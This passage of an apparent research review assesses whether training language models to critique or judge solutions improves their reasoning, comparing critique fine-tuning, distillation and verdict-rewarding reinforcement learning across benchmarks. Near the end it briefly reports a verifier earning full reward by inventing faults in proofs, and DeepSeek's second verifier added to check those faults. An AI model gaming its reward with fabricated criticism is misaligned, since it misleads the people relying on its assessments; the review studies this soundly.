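| WebInstruct critiques (Llama) | 28.2 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| MetaMathQA answers | 28.1 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| MetaMathQA critiques (Llama) | 31.1 | 30.7 | 38.3 |

Plain SFT raised MMLU-Pro by 8.1 points with WebInstruct and by 5.8 with MetaMathQA, so most of the gain on that benchmark doesn't require critiques. MetaMathQA contains no chemistry or history, so some of the gain may not require relevant subject matter either, and could come from a change in how the model lays out its answers. GPQA shows no consistent benefit from critiques. In the cleanest test of transfer from mathematics to science, the GPQA score was 30.8 before training on critiques of MetaMathQA solutions and 30.7 after. TheoremQA is the exception, with critiques ahead of plain answers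 in every comparison, but it is also the benchmark closest to mathematics.

### Noise and weak baselines

The gains over the untrained models look smaller when those models are measured more carefully. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores depend on far more than the random seed. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, moved results by up to 15 points. One model's AIME24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. The prompt format also affected scores, as did the maximum answer length, because a model that runs out of space before giving its answer gets no credit.

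They also tuned the settings for each model separately, which tends to help base models that scored poorly with someone else's prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wang, Yue and Chen reported 10.0 on AIME24, 40.0 on AMC23 and 16.1 on OlympiadBench, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 20.7, 56.2 and 29.0. On the five benchmarks common to both studies (treating MATH and MATH-500 as the same), the untrained model averages 27.0 in the original paper and 37.5 in the retest. With the higher baseline, CFT's score of 50.3 is an improvement of about 13 points instead of 23. Its lead over SFT doesn't change, because that comparison didn't use the untrained model.

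When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues downloaded and tested the published CFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 48.9 on the same five benchmarks, close to the original 50.3, which gives some reassurance about the trained model itself.

### Critiques of a single problem

If critique training mostly draws out ability that a model already has, it may not need 50,000 examples. Wang, Nie and colleagues tested this with critiques of solutions to one problem, the sail problem from the start of this report. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions, and seven proprietary models critiqued every solution, producing 700 critiques. The researchers removed critiques they found incorrect or inconsistent, trimmed the rest to 600, and trained on those. At a batch size of 512, the model had seen each critique eight or nine times by the first saved checkpoint. They chose checkpoints using a separate set of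 MATH problems that excluded MATH-500, which fixes the selection problem in the earlier paper.

After training on the critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.3 to 42.2. As a control, the researchers trained the same model on 600 correct solutions to the sail problem by the same seven teachers, and its average fell to 22.9. Reinforcement learning on the one problem raised it to 40.2 but took over 120 GPU-hours, compared with about 5 for training on the critiques.

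The paper also reports the gain over the stricter baseline, whose score it gives as 32.2. That figure seems to include a copying error. The paper uses an OlympiadBench score of 26.0, which Hochlehnert and colleagues list for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, instead of the 7-billion-parameter model's 29.0. Correcting this raises the baseline to 32.7 and makes the gain about 9.5 points. The gain is very uneven across benchmarks. Minerva-Math rose by 23.1 points and accounts for about 40% of the total, while AIME24 fell by 1.9.

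The sail problem also gave the best result of the four they tried. The others, on common divisors, a circle through three points and a 2,023rd derivative, gave averages of 37.9, 38.7 and 36.3. The mean gain over the corrected baseline across all four problems is about 6 points. Wang, Nie and colleagues suggest that moderately difficult problems work best because they produce both right and wrong solutions, but four problems are too few to establish that. Variety in the solutions also seems to help, since taking all 100 from a single model lowered the sail problem's result to 37.6 or 38.7, depending on the model.

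The 600 critiques on one wind-pressure problem probably brought out ability from pre-training rather than teaching the model much mathematics. The model trained on them scores practically the same as Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which trained on 2.5 million examples and averages 42.1 on the same benchmarks in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues. As with the spurious rewards described earlier, the size of the gain depended on the base model, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by only 4.2 points.

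It is less clear what the critiques contributed. Wang, Nie and colleagues prompted the teachers to add a correct solution, with the final answer in a box, whenever the student's was wrong. Many of the targets were therefore a critique followed by a solution in the format that mathematics benchmarks expect. The failure of SFT on the sail problem shows that repeating correct solutions to one question isn't enough, but it doesn't separate the effect of the criticism from that of the varied prompts.

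### The logic results

For the logic experiments in the one-problem paper, Wang, Nie and colleagues trained new copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of problems from the logic benchmark itself. The caption of their summary figure correctly labels the resulting 16-point gain "in-domain". The abstract, however, puts it next to a 15-point gain in mathematics, and a reader could easily misread this as evidence that mathematics critiques improved logic. Neither version of the paper reports how the model trained on the sail problem did in logic.

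What they do report is transfer between three BBEH tasks: Causal Understanding, Time Arithmetic and DisambiguationQA, which asks what ambiguous pronouns refer to.

| Source of the training problem | Causal Understanding | DisambiguationQA | Time Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Causal Understanding | 41.5 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| DisambiguationQA | 34.5 | 24.2 | 2.5 |
| Time Arithmetic | 37.0 | 28.3 | 14.0 |
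| One problem from each | 36.5 | 28.3 | 15.5 |

The average gain is 16.1 points on the task that supplied the training problem and 12.2 points on the other two, so about three-quarters of the gain carries over. SFT on a single example gains only 1.4 points on those two tasks.

That could be a general improvement in reasoning, but the table suggests the model may simply have learned to finish with a clear answer. Training on one Time Arithmetic problem improved DisambiguationQA more than training on any other single problem, though Time Arithmetic has little to do with pronouns. The untrained model also got only 6 of the 120 DisambiguationQA questions right. A score that low may well reflect unusable answers as much as bad reasoning, in which case any training that made the answers usable would help. But Time Arithmetic, which started even lower, gained nothing from training on DisambiguationQA.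 The experiment shows transfer between tasks within one benchmark, but the cause is unclear.

### Models that already reason well

Wang, Nie and colleagues had mixed results with strong reasoning models. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) also studied such models in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, using versions of Qwen that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning. Each model solved mathematics problems and critiqued its own solutions. The researchers then trained the model on the critiques whose verdicts agreed with the answer key. As a control, which they call self-distillation, they trained the same model on an equal number of its own correct solutions.

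This is a cleaner test than the earlier ones because the model has no stronger teacher to imitate. The answer key still adds outside information, but in both conditions.

| Model | Before | Own solutions | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| 7 billion | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| 14 billion | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

The scores are averages over AIME24, AIME25, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Training on critiques scored higher than training on the model's own solutions in every comparison, though the difference at 1.5 billion parameters is too small to mean much. The clearest gain was on AIME25, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.4 after training on critiques and 40.2 after training on its own solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 5.9 points between single runs of the same untrained model on that test. Wang,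 Song and colleagues averaged 16 samples per problem, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1.5 points for each model, so the 5.2-point lead is probably real, but the 2.3-point lead on AIME24 might not be.

All the training problems were mathematical, so GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, tests whether the gains transfer to another domain. Learning to criticise their own mathematics made some of these models slightly better at mathematics but had almost no effect on their science scores. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 47.1 to 48.7 with critique training, compared with 48.5 with self-distillation. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points, and the smallest model lost 0.6.

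### Training models to use critiques

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues argue that writing critiques is the wrong thing to practise, because a deployed model mostly has to write answers. In their method, Critique-Guided Distillation (CGD), the student model answers a question, a teacher critiques the answer, and the teacher then writes a better one. The student trains to produce the teacher's improved answer ŷ when it sees the question x, its own attempt y′ and the critique c:

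$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y', c)\right]$$

After training, the student gets only the question. The idea is that practice at improving flawed answers also makes its first attempts better.

With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the teacher, CGD raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.3 to 46.9. SFT on the same teacher's solutions reached 43.7, and CFT with the same teacher reached only 41.5. Much of CGD's lead comes from AMC23, where it got 15 of 40 questions right and CFT got 9. Without AMC23, CGD leads CFT by about 3 points and SFT by about 1.5.

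For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the reasoning model S1.1-32B as the teacher for both methods, the paper's table lists average scores of 49.0 for CGD and 46.9 for CFT. But the individual CFT scores in that row average 42.2, so CGD's lead is 6.8 points, not 2.1. The claimed gain of 22.6 points over the untrained model is inflated because it relies on the low baseline that Hochlehnert and colleagues corrected. Against their figures, the gain is about 13 points.

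The contest results give the sharpening account some support. On AIME24, CGD raised Llama's score from 3.3% to 16.7% (from one question to five) with a single attempt and greedy decoding. With 32 attempts per question, the chance of at least one correct answer was nearly the same before and after training, at 36.7% and 37.8%. CGD made correct answers more likely on a single attempt, but the untrained model could already produce most of them given enough attempts. On AIME25, the trained model was still ahead at 32 attempts (20.0% against 12.2%), though the untrained model's result varied widely between runs.

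### Does the content of the critique matter?

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues ran a control close to the one suggested earlier, in which shuffled critiques replace real ones. They built three training sets from about 10,000 problems, keeping the student answers and improved answers the same and changing only the critiques. One set had the real critiques, one had critiques of unrelated problems, and one repeated a fixed statement that the answer was incorrect and needed correcting.

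| Critique in the prompt | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Fixed sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Specific but irrelevant | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

The scores are means over three seeds, with all standard deviations below 2 points. Real critiques were best on every test in the table, and irrelevant ones were worse than a sentence with no useful content. On AMC23, irrelevant critiques left the model below its untrained score of 22.5. On GSM8K, where the model was already near its ceiling, all three conditions scored about 85.6. The model evidently used the critiques' content, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that any text in the form of a critique will work.

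The effect is modest, however. On MATH-500, where the untrained model scored 50.6, training with the fixed sentence gained 3.4 points and training with real critiques gained 4.9. On AMC23, real critiques beat the fixed sentence by two questions. The experiment also can't show the full value of criticism. In all three conditions, the teacher had read the real critique before writing the improved answer, so even the students given useless critiques learned from answers that good critiques had shaped.

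It also doesn't settle the question for CFT, where the critique is the training target rather than part of the prompt. The closest evidence for CFT is the drop from 57.1 to 52.0 with a weaker teacher, but a weaker teacher changes the style of the critiques as well as their accuracy. Neither CFT paper includes a run with reversed or shuffled verdicts.

In a related experiment, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained on 25,000 examples with different proportions of correct student answers. An equal mix of correct and incorrect answers gave an average of 39.9, compared with 38.6 for all correct answers and 36.8 for all incorrect ones, which is mild evidence against training only on errors. They also gave the trained model a nonsensical critique that brought up the quadratic formula in a problem about prime numbers. It ignored the critique and answered correctly, while the original Llama was misled.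 This selectivity is desirable, but they print the full outputs for only one problem.

### Transfer to code

The best evidence for domain transfer in this group of studies comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming tasks. CGD raised Llama's score from 59.7 to 64.6, although Kapusuzoglu and colleagues say the training data contained no code. Ordinary SFT on the same questions lowered the score to 57.8, and SFT on the teacher's solutions lowered it to 58.7, so neither the questions nor the teacher's style explains the gain.

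It is still a gain of only eight tasks on one benchmark. The other broad tests hardly moved. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, an older and easier relative of BBEH, slipped from 48.3 to 47.1, and a test of multi-step reasoning over stories rose from 37.8 to 39.3. Nor does the result help the case for writing critiques, since CFT with the GPT-4o data reached only 60.3 on HumanEval, one task more than the untrained model. (Critique-Coder, which belongs with the reinforcement-learning methods in the next section, trains models to judge code directly.)

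### The dispute over instruction following

The two main papers' results differ most on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that can be checked mechanically. Wang, Yue and Chen found that CFT slightly improved scores. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that training on the same GPT-4o critiques lowered Llama's score by more than 21 points, and they describe the damage as inherent in training models to write critiques.

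| Starting model | Before | After SFT | After CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 26.6 | 31.5 to 32.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.9 | 76.6 to 77.5 | 55.6 |

The obvious difference is the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model for mathematics that was bad at following instructions, so new training had little of that ability to damage, and almost any practice at responding to requests would help. All three kinds of SFT helped it nearly as much as CFT did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, and new training could overwrite what it had learned.

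There is independent evidence that it matters whether training starts from a base or an instruction-tuned model. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write how-to instructions, applied the same SFT data to both versions of three models. On the study's own test, the base versions changed by between −0.3 and +1.2 points, while the instruction-tuned versions lost 1.2, 2.9 and 8.2 points.

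Ordinary SFT barely changed Llama's IFEval score, so the starting model can't fully explain the drop, and something about the critiques must have caused harm. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues show the CFT-trained Llama answering ordinary true-or-false questions and then adding "Conclusion: right", as if it were still grading a student's answer. They call this format drift. IFEval checks whether responses meet requirements such as ending with a certain phrase or staying under a word limit, so format drift could make the model fail many items without any loss of understanding.

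The most likely explanation is therefore that the model had a skill to lose and the training text looked very different from a normal answer. Huan and colleagues' SFT on long reasoning traces showed that critiques aren't the only training text that can cause such a loss. The Qwen base model that lost so much on IFEval in that study already followed instructions well, so a model's starting score may predict the risk better than the label "base" or "instruction-tuned".

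The training settings could also have contributed. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used a batch size of 64, so one pass through the 50,000 critiques took about 780 updates, compared with 98 in the original recipe, though each update was smaller. They rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but their tests show that CFT is sensitive to its settings. Raising the learning rate from one millionth to five millionths, the rate in the original paper, lowered CFT's average on six mathematics and theorem benchmarks from 39.3 to 30.1, while CGD's fell only from 44.8 to 42.2. They report no IFEval scores at other settings, and none for CFT with the Llama teacher that CGD used.

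Training the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same critiques, with the same settings, would separate these explanations. Mixing some ordinary solutions into the critiques would also be worthwhile, so that the model still trains on normal answers. When Wang, Yue and Chen mixed in such solutions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its mathematics average fell from 57.1 to 54.8, but they give no IFEval score for the mixture.

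## Reinforcement learning that rewards correct judgements

Critique fine-tuning leaves open the possibility that the student is merely imitating a stronger teacher. Reinforcement learning can rule this out, because the model writes its own assessment of a proposed answer and earns a reward only for the right verdict. If it then solves new problems better, it can't have done so by copying someone else's critiques. (Methods such as SCoRe, which reward a corrected answer instead of a verdict, come in the next section.)

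The design leaves other explanations open. Reinforcement learning with random rewards can improve some Qwen models, and none of the main experiments below includes a run with shuffled verdict labels to test whether the gains depend on correct labels. A model can also judge whether 12 is the right answer to the sail problem by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. Its verdict will usually be right when its solution is right, so rewarding correct verdicts partly rewards correct solutions. Transfer would then be unsurprising and weak evidence for the value of doubt.

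### Training on verdicts alone

Chen and colleagues reward a model only for judging solutions correctly, not for solving problems. At each training step, the model writes eight solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program marks them against the answer key. The researchers discard malformed or overlong solutions, along with any problem the model got wrong all eight times. From the rest they pick 128 solutions, spread over many problems and split equally between right and wrong. The model judges each of these eight times, and the researchers train it with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts.

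The solutions are "on-policy", meaning that the current version of the model generates them. As the model changes, so do the mistakes it has to recognise. For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting models to solve problems from the same dataset, also for 1,000 steps. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and average answer length in tokens.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Length, trained to solve | Length, trained to judge |
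|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

A model rewarded for correct judgements, but not for solving problems, did about as well as one rewarded only for solving them, and at 7 billion parameters it used about a quarter of the tokens. At that size the two models were nearly tied overall, but the judging model led by 3.8 points on MATH-500 and 3.1 on AIME24 and trailed by 5.6 on AMC23 and 6.4 on AIME25.

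Another test measured how well the models recover from a mistake in the middle of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues collected the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite it into partial solutions containing errors. Each model then had to continue from the faulty start. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than either the starting model or the one trained to solve, which had barely improved. This is the most direct sign that practice at judging can help a model solve problems, because the model had to notice the error without being asked to judge the reasoning.

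The training also made the smallest model's verdicts more useful for choosing between its own answers. On OlympiadBench, the trained model scored 25.8% when it chose the most common of many answers, and 27.2% when it also took its verdicts into account. Using verdicts in the same way lowered the untrained model's score on Minerva-Math from 14.3% to 10.7%.

Chen and colleagues report that learning to judge improves solving but learning to solve doesn't improve judging. Their results at 7 billion parameters don't fit this well. Training to solve raised accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly as much as training to judge did (69.5%). The asymmetry is clear only in the two smaller models.

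### The missing baseline

Chen and colleagues' main comparison lacks scores from before training, but other parts of the paper and other publications fill some of the gap.

The only directly comparable figures are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they are based on majority votes instead of single answers. Its average score on four benchmarks was 23.1 before training, 23.4 after training to solve and 25.1 after training to judge.

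For the larger models, the comparison has to use scores from different papers. *ScaleDiff* (2025) and *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) both give scores for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over several runs. Liu, Liang and colleagues sampled more randomly and didn't test on AIME25.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, *ScaleDiff* | 77.5 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
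| Before training, Liu, Liang and colleagues | 73.8 | 10.0 | |
| Trained to solve | 70.9 | 16.3 | 18.1 |
| Trained to judge | 74.7 | 19.4 | 11.7 |

Training to judge seems to have helped on AIME24 and left the other two benchmarks roughly unchanged. Against the *ScaleDiff* baseline, either kind of training raises the average over all three by about two points. The MATH scores are also close to those in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which lists 75.5, 65.9 and 55.2 on the full MATH test for the three untrained models, from largest to smallest. After training to judge, they scored 74.7, 65.6 and 54.6 on MATH-500.

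These comparisons are rough because scores depend heavily on test settings. The smallest model scored 55.2 in Alibaba's own tests but only 37.5 in those of Liu, Liang and colleagues. Still, the ordinary training looks weak. It left the 3-billion-parameter model at 59.6 on MATH-500, about six points below the published MATH score for the untrained model. Training may therefore have made the control worse, so matching it is a modest achievement.

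The shorter answers call for the same caution. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judging models detect likely errors sooner and do less unproductive checking. But they don't report answer lengths for the untrained models, and reinforcement learning on solving problems often makes answers longer. The judging model may have kept its original, shorter style while the model trained on solving became wordier.

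All the training and test problems are mathematical, so any gain is transfer from one mathematical task to another. Chen and colleagues note that they haven't tested larger models or other subjects.

### Adding judgement to ordinary training

Liu, Liang and colleagues tested whether judging adds anything to training that already rewards correct solutions, which is a more practical question and has a better control. They trained three Qwen2.5 base models to solve problems, then trained a second copy of each with the same settings, except that at each step the copy also judged a sample of its own new solutions. The sample was an eighth the size of the problem batch.

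| Base model | Solving accuracy, solving only | Solving accuracy, with judging | Judging accuracy, solving only | Judging accuracy, with judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 |
| 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 |

Training greatly improved judging but hardly improved solving, which is evidence against a shared skill. Most of the small gain in solving comes from the AMC23 benchmark. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's gain falls from 1.2 points to 0.3.

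However, the improvement in judging is partly an illusion. Each model judged its own answers, most of which were wrong. The smallest model solved 24.4% of problems, so it could have judged about 76% of its answers correctly by rejecting them all, slightly more than the 74.5% it achieved. The version trained only to solve problems seems to have accepted nearly all of its answers, since it scored 26.8% and accepting every answer would have scored 24.0%. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore be a move from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything. Chen and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions to prevent this, but the training procedure here has no such step.

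There was also some real improvement in judging. The smallest model solved 54.6% of MATH-500 problems and judged answers with 75.9% accuracy, which it could not have reached by accepting or rejecting every answer. The 7-billion-parameter model judged with 83.8% accuracy on the same test, nine points higher than if it had accepted every answer.

The added training also occasionally changed how models checked their work while solving problems. One problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to solve answered 222 and checked only that it was divisible by 2 and by 3, which makes it a multiple of 6. The version also trained to judge answered 2220 and checked that it was divisible by 10 as well. Answers containing words such as "verify" or "recheck" became about one percentage point more common in the two larger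 models, which is too small a change to affect the average much.

How the two tasks are combined may matter. Chen and colleagues compared several schedules, including the joint training from *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025), which mixes solving and judging within each step. At 7 billion parameters, joint training averaged 37.2, below the 38.9 from solving alone. Training on judging and then solving gave 38.7, and alternating phases of the two gave 40.3. Alternating also did best at 1.5 billion parameters, with 22.7 against 20.2 for solving alone. At 3 billion, alternating reached 29.4 and judging alone 29.5, so solving practice added nothing there. The gains from alternation are between 0.9 and 2.5 points, and the judging requires extra computation.

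### From code to logic

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for domain transfer in this group of studies. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 23,000 programming problems. These models already reason at length before answering. In ordinary training, the model writes a program and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. For the new version, the researchers turned a random 20% of the problems into judging tasks, in which the model read a problem with a candidate program and had to say whether the program was correct.

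Another Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, wrote the candidate programs. It solved only 32.2% of the problems, while the 4-billion-parameter model being trained solved 43.7%, so the larger model was not a stronger teacher. The labels are somewhat noisy because a program counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. To save time, the researchers had also removed tests with long inputs, which are often the ones that expose slow programs.

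| Model | Before training | Solving only | With 20% judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, coding average | 44.8 | 45.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, coding average | 48.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, four BBEH logic tasks | 46.7 | 48.8 | 52.8 |

In coding, judging raised the two models' scores by 1.5 and 1.7 points over ordinary training. The researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on one of the benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, and then reported that score as a result. This selection inflates the smaller model's headline result of 59.0, but it doesn't explain the lead over ordinary training, which is 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger when LiveCodeBench is excluded.

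The logic results matter more here because the training data contained only programming, while the tests covered time arithmetic, ambiguous pronouns, puzzles about who owns what, and reasoning from the rules of invented board games. Critique-Coder scored 6.1 points higher than the untrained model. Ordinary training on the same problems accounts for 2.1 of those points, so the remaining 4 are the best estimate of what judging contributed.

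That estimate is promising but uncertain. Judging helped on all four tasks, by 3.5 to 4.5 points. The pronoun task has 120 questions and the other three have 200 each, so the total advantage is about 28 questions out of 720. If the two models' results were independent, that would be about 1.5 standard errors. The true standard error is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but it doesn't include variation between training runs. Ruan and colleagues also tested only four of the 23 BBEH tasks, and only with the smaller model.

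Replacing all the solving practice with judging hurt performance. The smaller model's coding average after training was 47.2 with 20% judging and 46.2 with 50%. With 100%, it fell to 44.5, just below the untrained model's 44.8. The judging-only model beat the untrained one on only one coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, which was also used to select the checkpoint. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, the score fell from 20.9 to 17.6, a drop of about five tasks.

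This result makes the mathematics finding look less general. Ruan and colleagues suggest that too much judging makes the model inclined to analyse solutions instead of writing them. The difference between the subjects may also contribute. A mathematics answer is short, so solving the problem afresh is a good way to check it. To judge a long program, a model can look for a bug or trace an example without writing a program of its own, so it gets little practice at the task it will be tested on. The two studies also differ in their starting models and in who wrote the solutions, so comparing them can't show why their results differ.

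Critique-Coder's judgements didn't help it choose between finished programs. The smaller model wrote ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and judged each one 64 times, but keeping the program with the most favourable verdicts didn't improve the score. Ruan and colleagues argue that training improved the model's checking during its reasoning, before it commits to an answer. Its reasoning did become longer, which fits that explanation, but the extra length could itself account for some of the gain, since models of this kind often do better when they reason for longer. Giving the same model more reasoning at test time raised its LiveCodeBench score from 59.0 to 62.0. A comparison at equal length would show how much of the gain on logic comes from better checking.

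### From household tasks to science questions

In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between more distant tasks, from choosing actions in a simulated house to answering graduate-level science questions. They started with ALFWorld, a text-based environment in which a model does chores such as cleaning a spoon and putting it on the dining table. A specialised model supplied expert demonstrations. At each of 10,240 moments in these demonstrations, the researchers paired the expert's action with one that Qwen3-8B had proposed, and dropped the pair if the two were identical.

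During training, the model sees the task, the recent history and both actions in random order. It reasons about them and picks one. Choosing the expert's action earns a reward of 1, choosing a permitted alternative earns 0.1, and failing to use the required format incurs a penalty of 0.5. The labels always mark the expert's action as correct, although two actions can sometimes be equally good.

Before training, the model chose the expert's action in 45.0% of 400 held-out pairs, slightly below chance. This is understandable, since the alternative in each pair was an action the model itself had proposed. After training, it chose the expert's action in 86.5% of the pairs.

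The researchers then tested several versions on mathematics and science, without any training in either subject.

| Qwen3-8B after training on household tasks | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.93 | 51.52 |
| Imitation of the expert | 87.00 | 44.61 |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 87.07 | 52.36 |
| Choosing between actions | 87.73 | 53.37 |

Training on choices raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 1.85 points and the MATH-500 score by 0.80, or about four questions on each test. The GPQA scores are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.89 before training and 0.63 after, so chance could easily account for the GPQA gain. All three runs after training evaluated the same trained model, so they don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

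The fall to 44.61 after imitation is much larger and almost certainly real. The expert demonstrations consist of short actions with little reasoning, and learning to reproduce them seems to have damaged the model's reasoning on hard science questions. But comparing the model trained to choose with the imitation model doesn't isolate the effect of judging. Ordinary reinforcement learning after imitation brought the score back to 52.36, one point behind the model trained to choose, and a method that trained on written reflections about errors reached 52.86. Training on choices probably preserved the model's general reasoning and may have improved it very slightly.

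Liu, Liu and colleagues describe one case in which the trained model checked its work on a physics question about a pion decaying into a muon and a neutrino. It added up the energies in two of the wrong options and rejected both because the totals didn't match the pion's rest energy. The untrained model didn't check the options systematically. The example illustrates the hoped-for behaviour, but the small change in the average score suggests that such checking seldom made a difference.

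#### Controls on the household tasks

Evidence for task transfer is much stronger on agent tasks, where the trained model must produce actions without seeing any candidates. Training the model only to choose between candidates raised its success rate in ALFWorld from 50.0% to 62.1%. This training worked better still when followed by imitation training, and the researchers compared that combination with using the same number of training passes for more imitation. They repeated the comparison in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld, a set of text-based school science experiments.

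| Training | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then more imitation | 84.8 | 79.1 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| Choices, then imitation | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Imitation, then twice as much reinforcement learning | 90.0 | 89.8 | 33.4 | 20.1 |
| Choices, then imitation and reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

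Extra training doesn't explain the advantage. The models in the last two rows had equal amounts of training, but comparing them overstates the new method's lead, because the additional reinforcement learning made the control worse. The new method leads the control that had less training by 0.7 to 4.1 points.

Another set of controls kept the same pairs of actions and changed only how the model learned from them. On ScienceWorld, the full method scored 34.6, compared with 30.1 for supervised training on the expert's choice followed by the same later stages, and 28.1 for reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The reasoning therefore seems to matter there. On the new ALFWorld settings, both simpler methods scored about a point higher than the full method. These controls are good evidence that practice at judging helps a model act in the same environment. The researchers didn't run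 them on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond, where they would have tested domain transfer.

#### Resistance to a false rationale

Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the trained model would follow bad reasons. They inserted a plausible but wrong rationale for the inferior action, as if the model had just written it, and asked for the final choice. Training raised the rate of correct choices from 2.25% to 50.75% and lowered the rate of following the false rationale from 81.75% to 28.25%.

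This is a large improvement in resistance to misleading reasoning, but the trained model was still easily influenced. With no rationale, it chose correctly 80.75% of the time, so the false rationale lowered its accuracy by 30 points. Because every inserted rationale was wrong, the test also can't show whether the model trusts selectively or generally disregards earlier reasoning. The pairs came from ALFWorld, so the result doesn't show that the model would resist false arguments on other subjects.

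### Images and larger models

LLaVA-Critic-R1, which Xiyao Wang and colleagues released in 2025, extends the approach to models that process images. Each training example is a question about an image, with two answers and a label marking the better one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was rewarded for choosing the better answer. It then improved by an average of 5.7% on 26 benchmarks that required it to answer questions itself, and did about as well as models trained directly on visual reasoning.

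This result usefully adds to the mathematics results because the tests are broad. But the comparison with the untrained model doesn't separate the effect of practice at judging from the general effects of reinforcement learning. The training questions also cover many kinds of images, so the result is better evidence for transfer to new tasks than for transfer to new domains.

DeepSeekMath-V2, also from 2025, shows that rewards for judgement can work in a system with hundreds of billions of parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it to write mathematical proofs. An answer key is of little use for grading these, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by faulty steps. The company therefore first trained a verifier to grade proofs as wrong, partly right or fully right, using grades from human experts. It then used the verifier's grades to reward a model that writes proofs. That model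 also had to assess its own proof, and part of its reward depended on whether the assessment was accurate, so it received more reward for admitting a flaw than for claiming that a flawed proof was complete.

The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students. It used a lot of computation at test time to write, check and refine many proofs. These results show that a model trained to find fault with its own work can reason extremely well at large scale. They don't show how well the same model would have done if it had been rewarded only for its proofs, and they concern only mathematics.

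DeepSeek also found that when only verdicts are rewarded, a verifier can get the full reward for grading a bad proof as wrong even if it invents the fault. The company therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the faults reported by the first were real, and made the second verifier's score part of the first's reward. The smaller experiments on mathematics and code lack this check, so their models could learn to reach the right verdict for bad reasons. This matters if people will read the criticism as well as the verdict.

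### Critics that advise other models

Some studies train a critic to help another model instead of itself. They can show that criticism is useful without showing that the critic has become better at solving problems.

In CTRL, a method that Zhihui Xie and colleagues published in 2025, a critic model reads a program written by a second model and gives feedback. The second model, which doesn't change during training, revises its program, and the critic earns a reward if the revision passes the tests. Repeated rounds of feedback and revision raised success on difficult programming benchmarks by up to 106% in relative terms. The feedback also helped models stronger than the one the critic had trained with. This transfer is useful, but it is limited to the value of the advice, because the second model still writes the programs.

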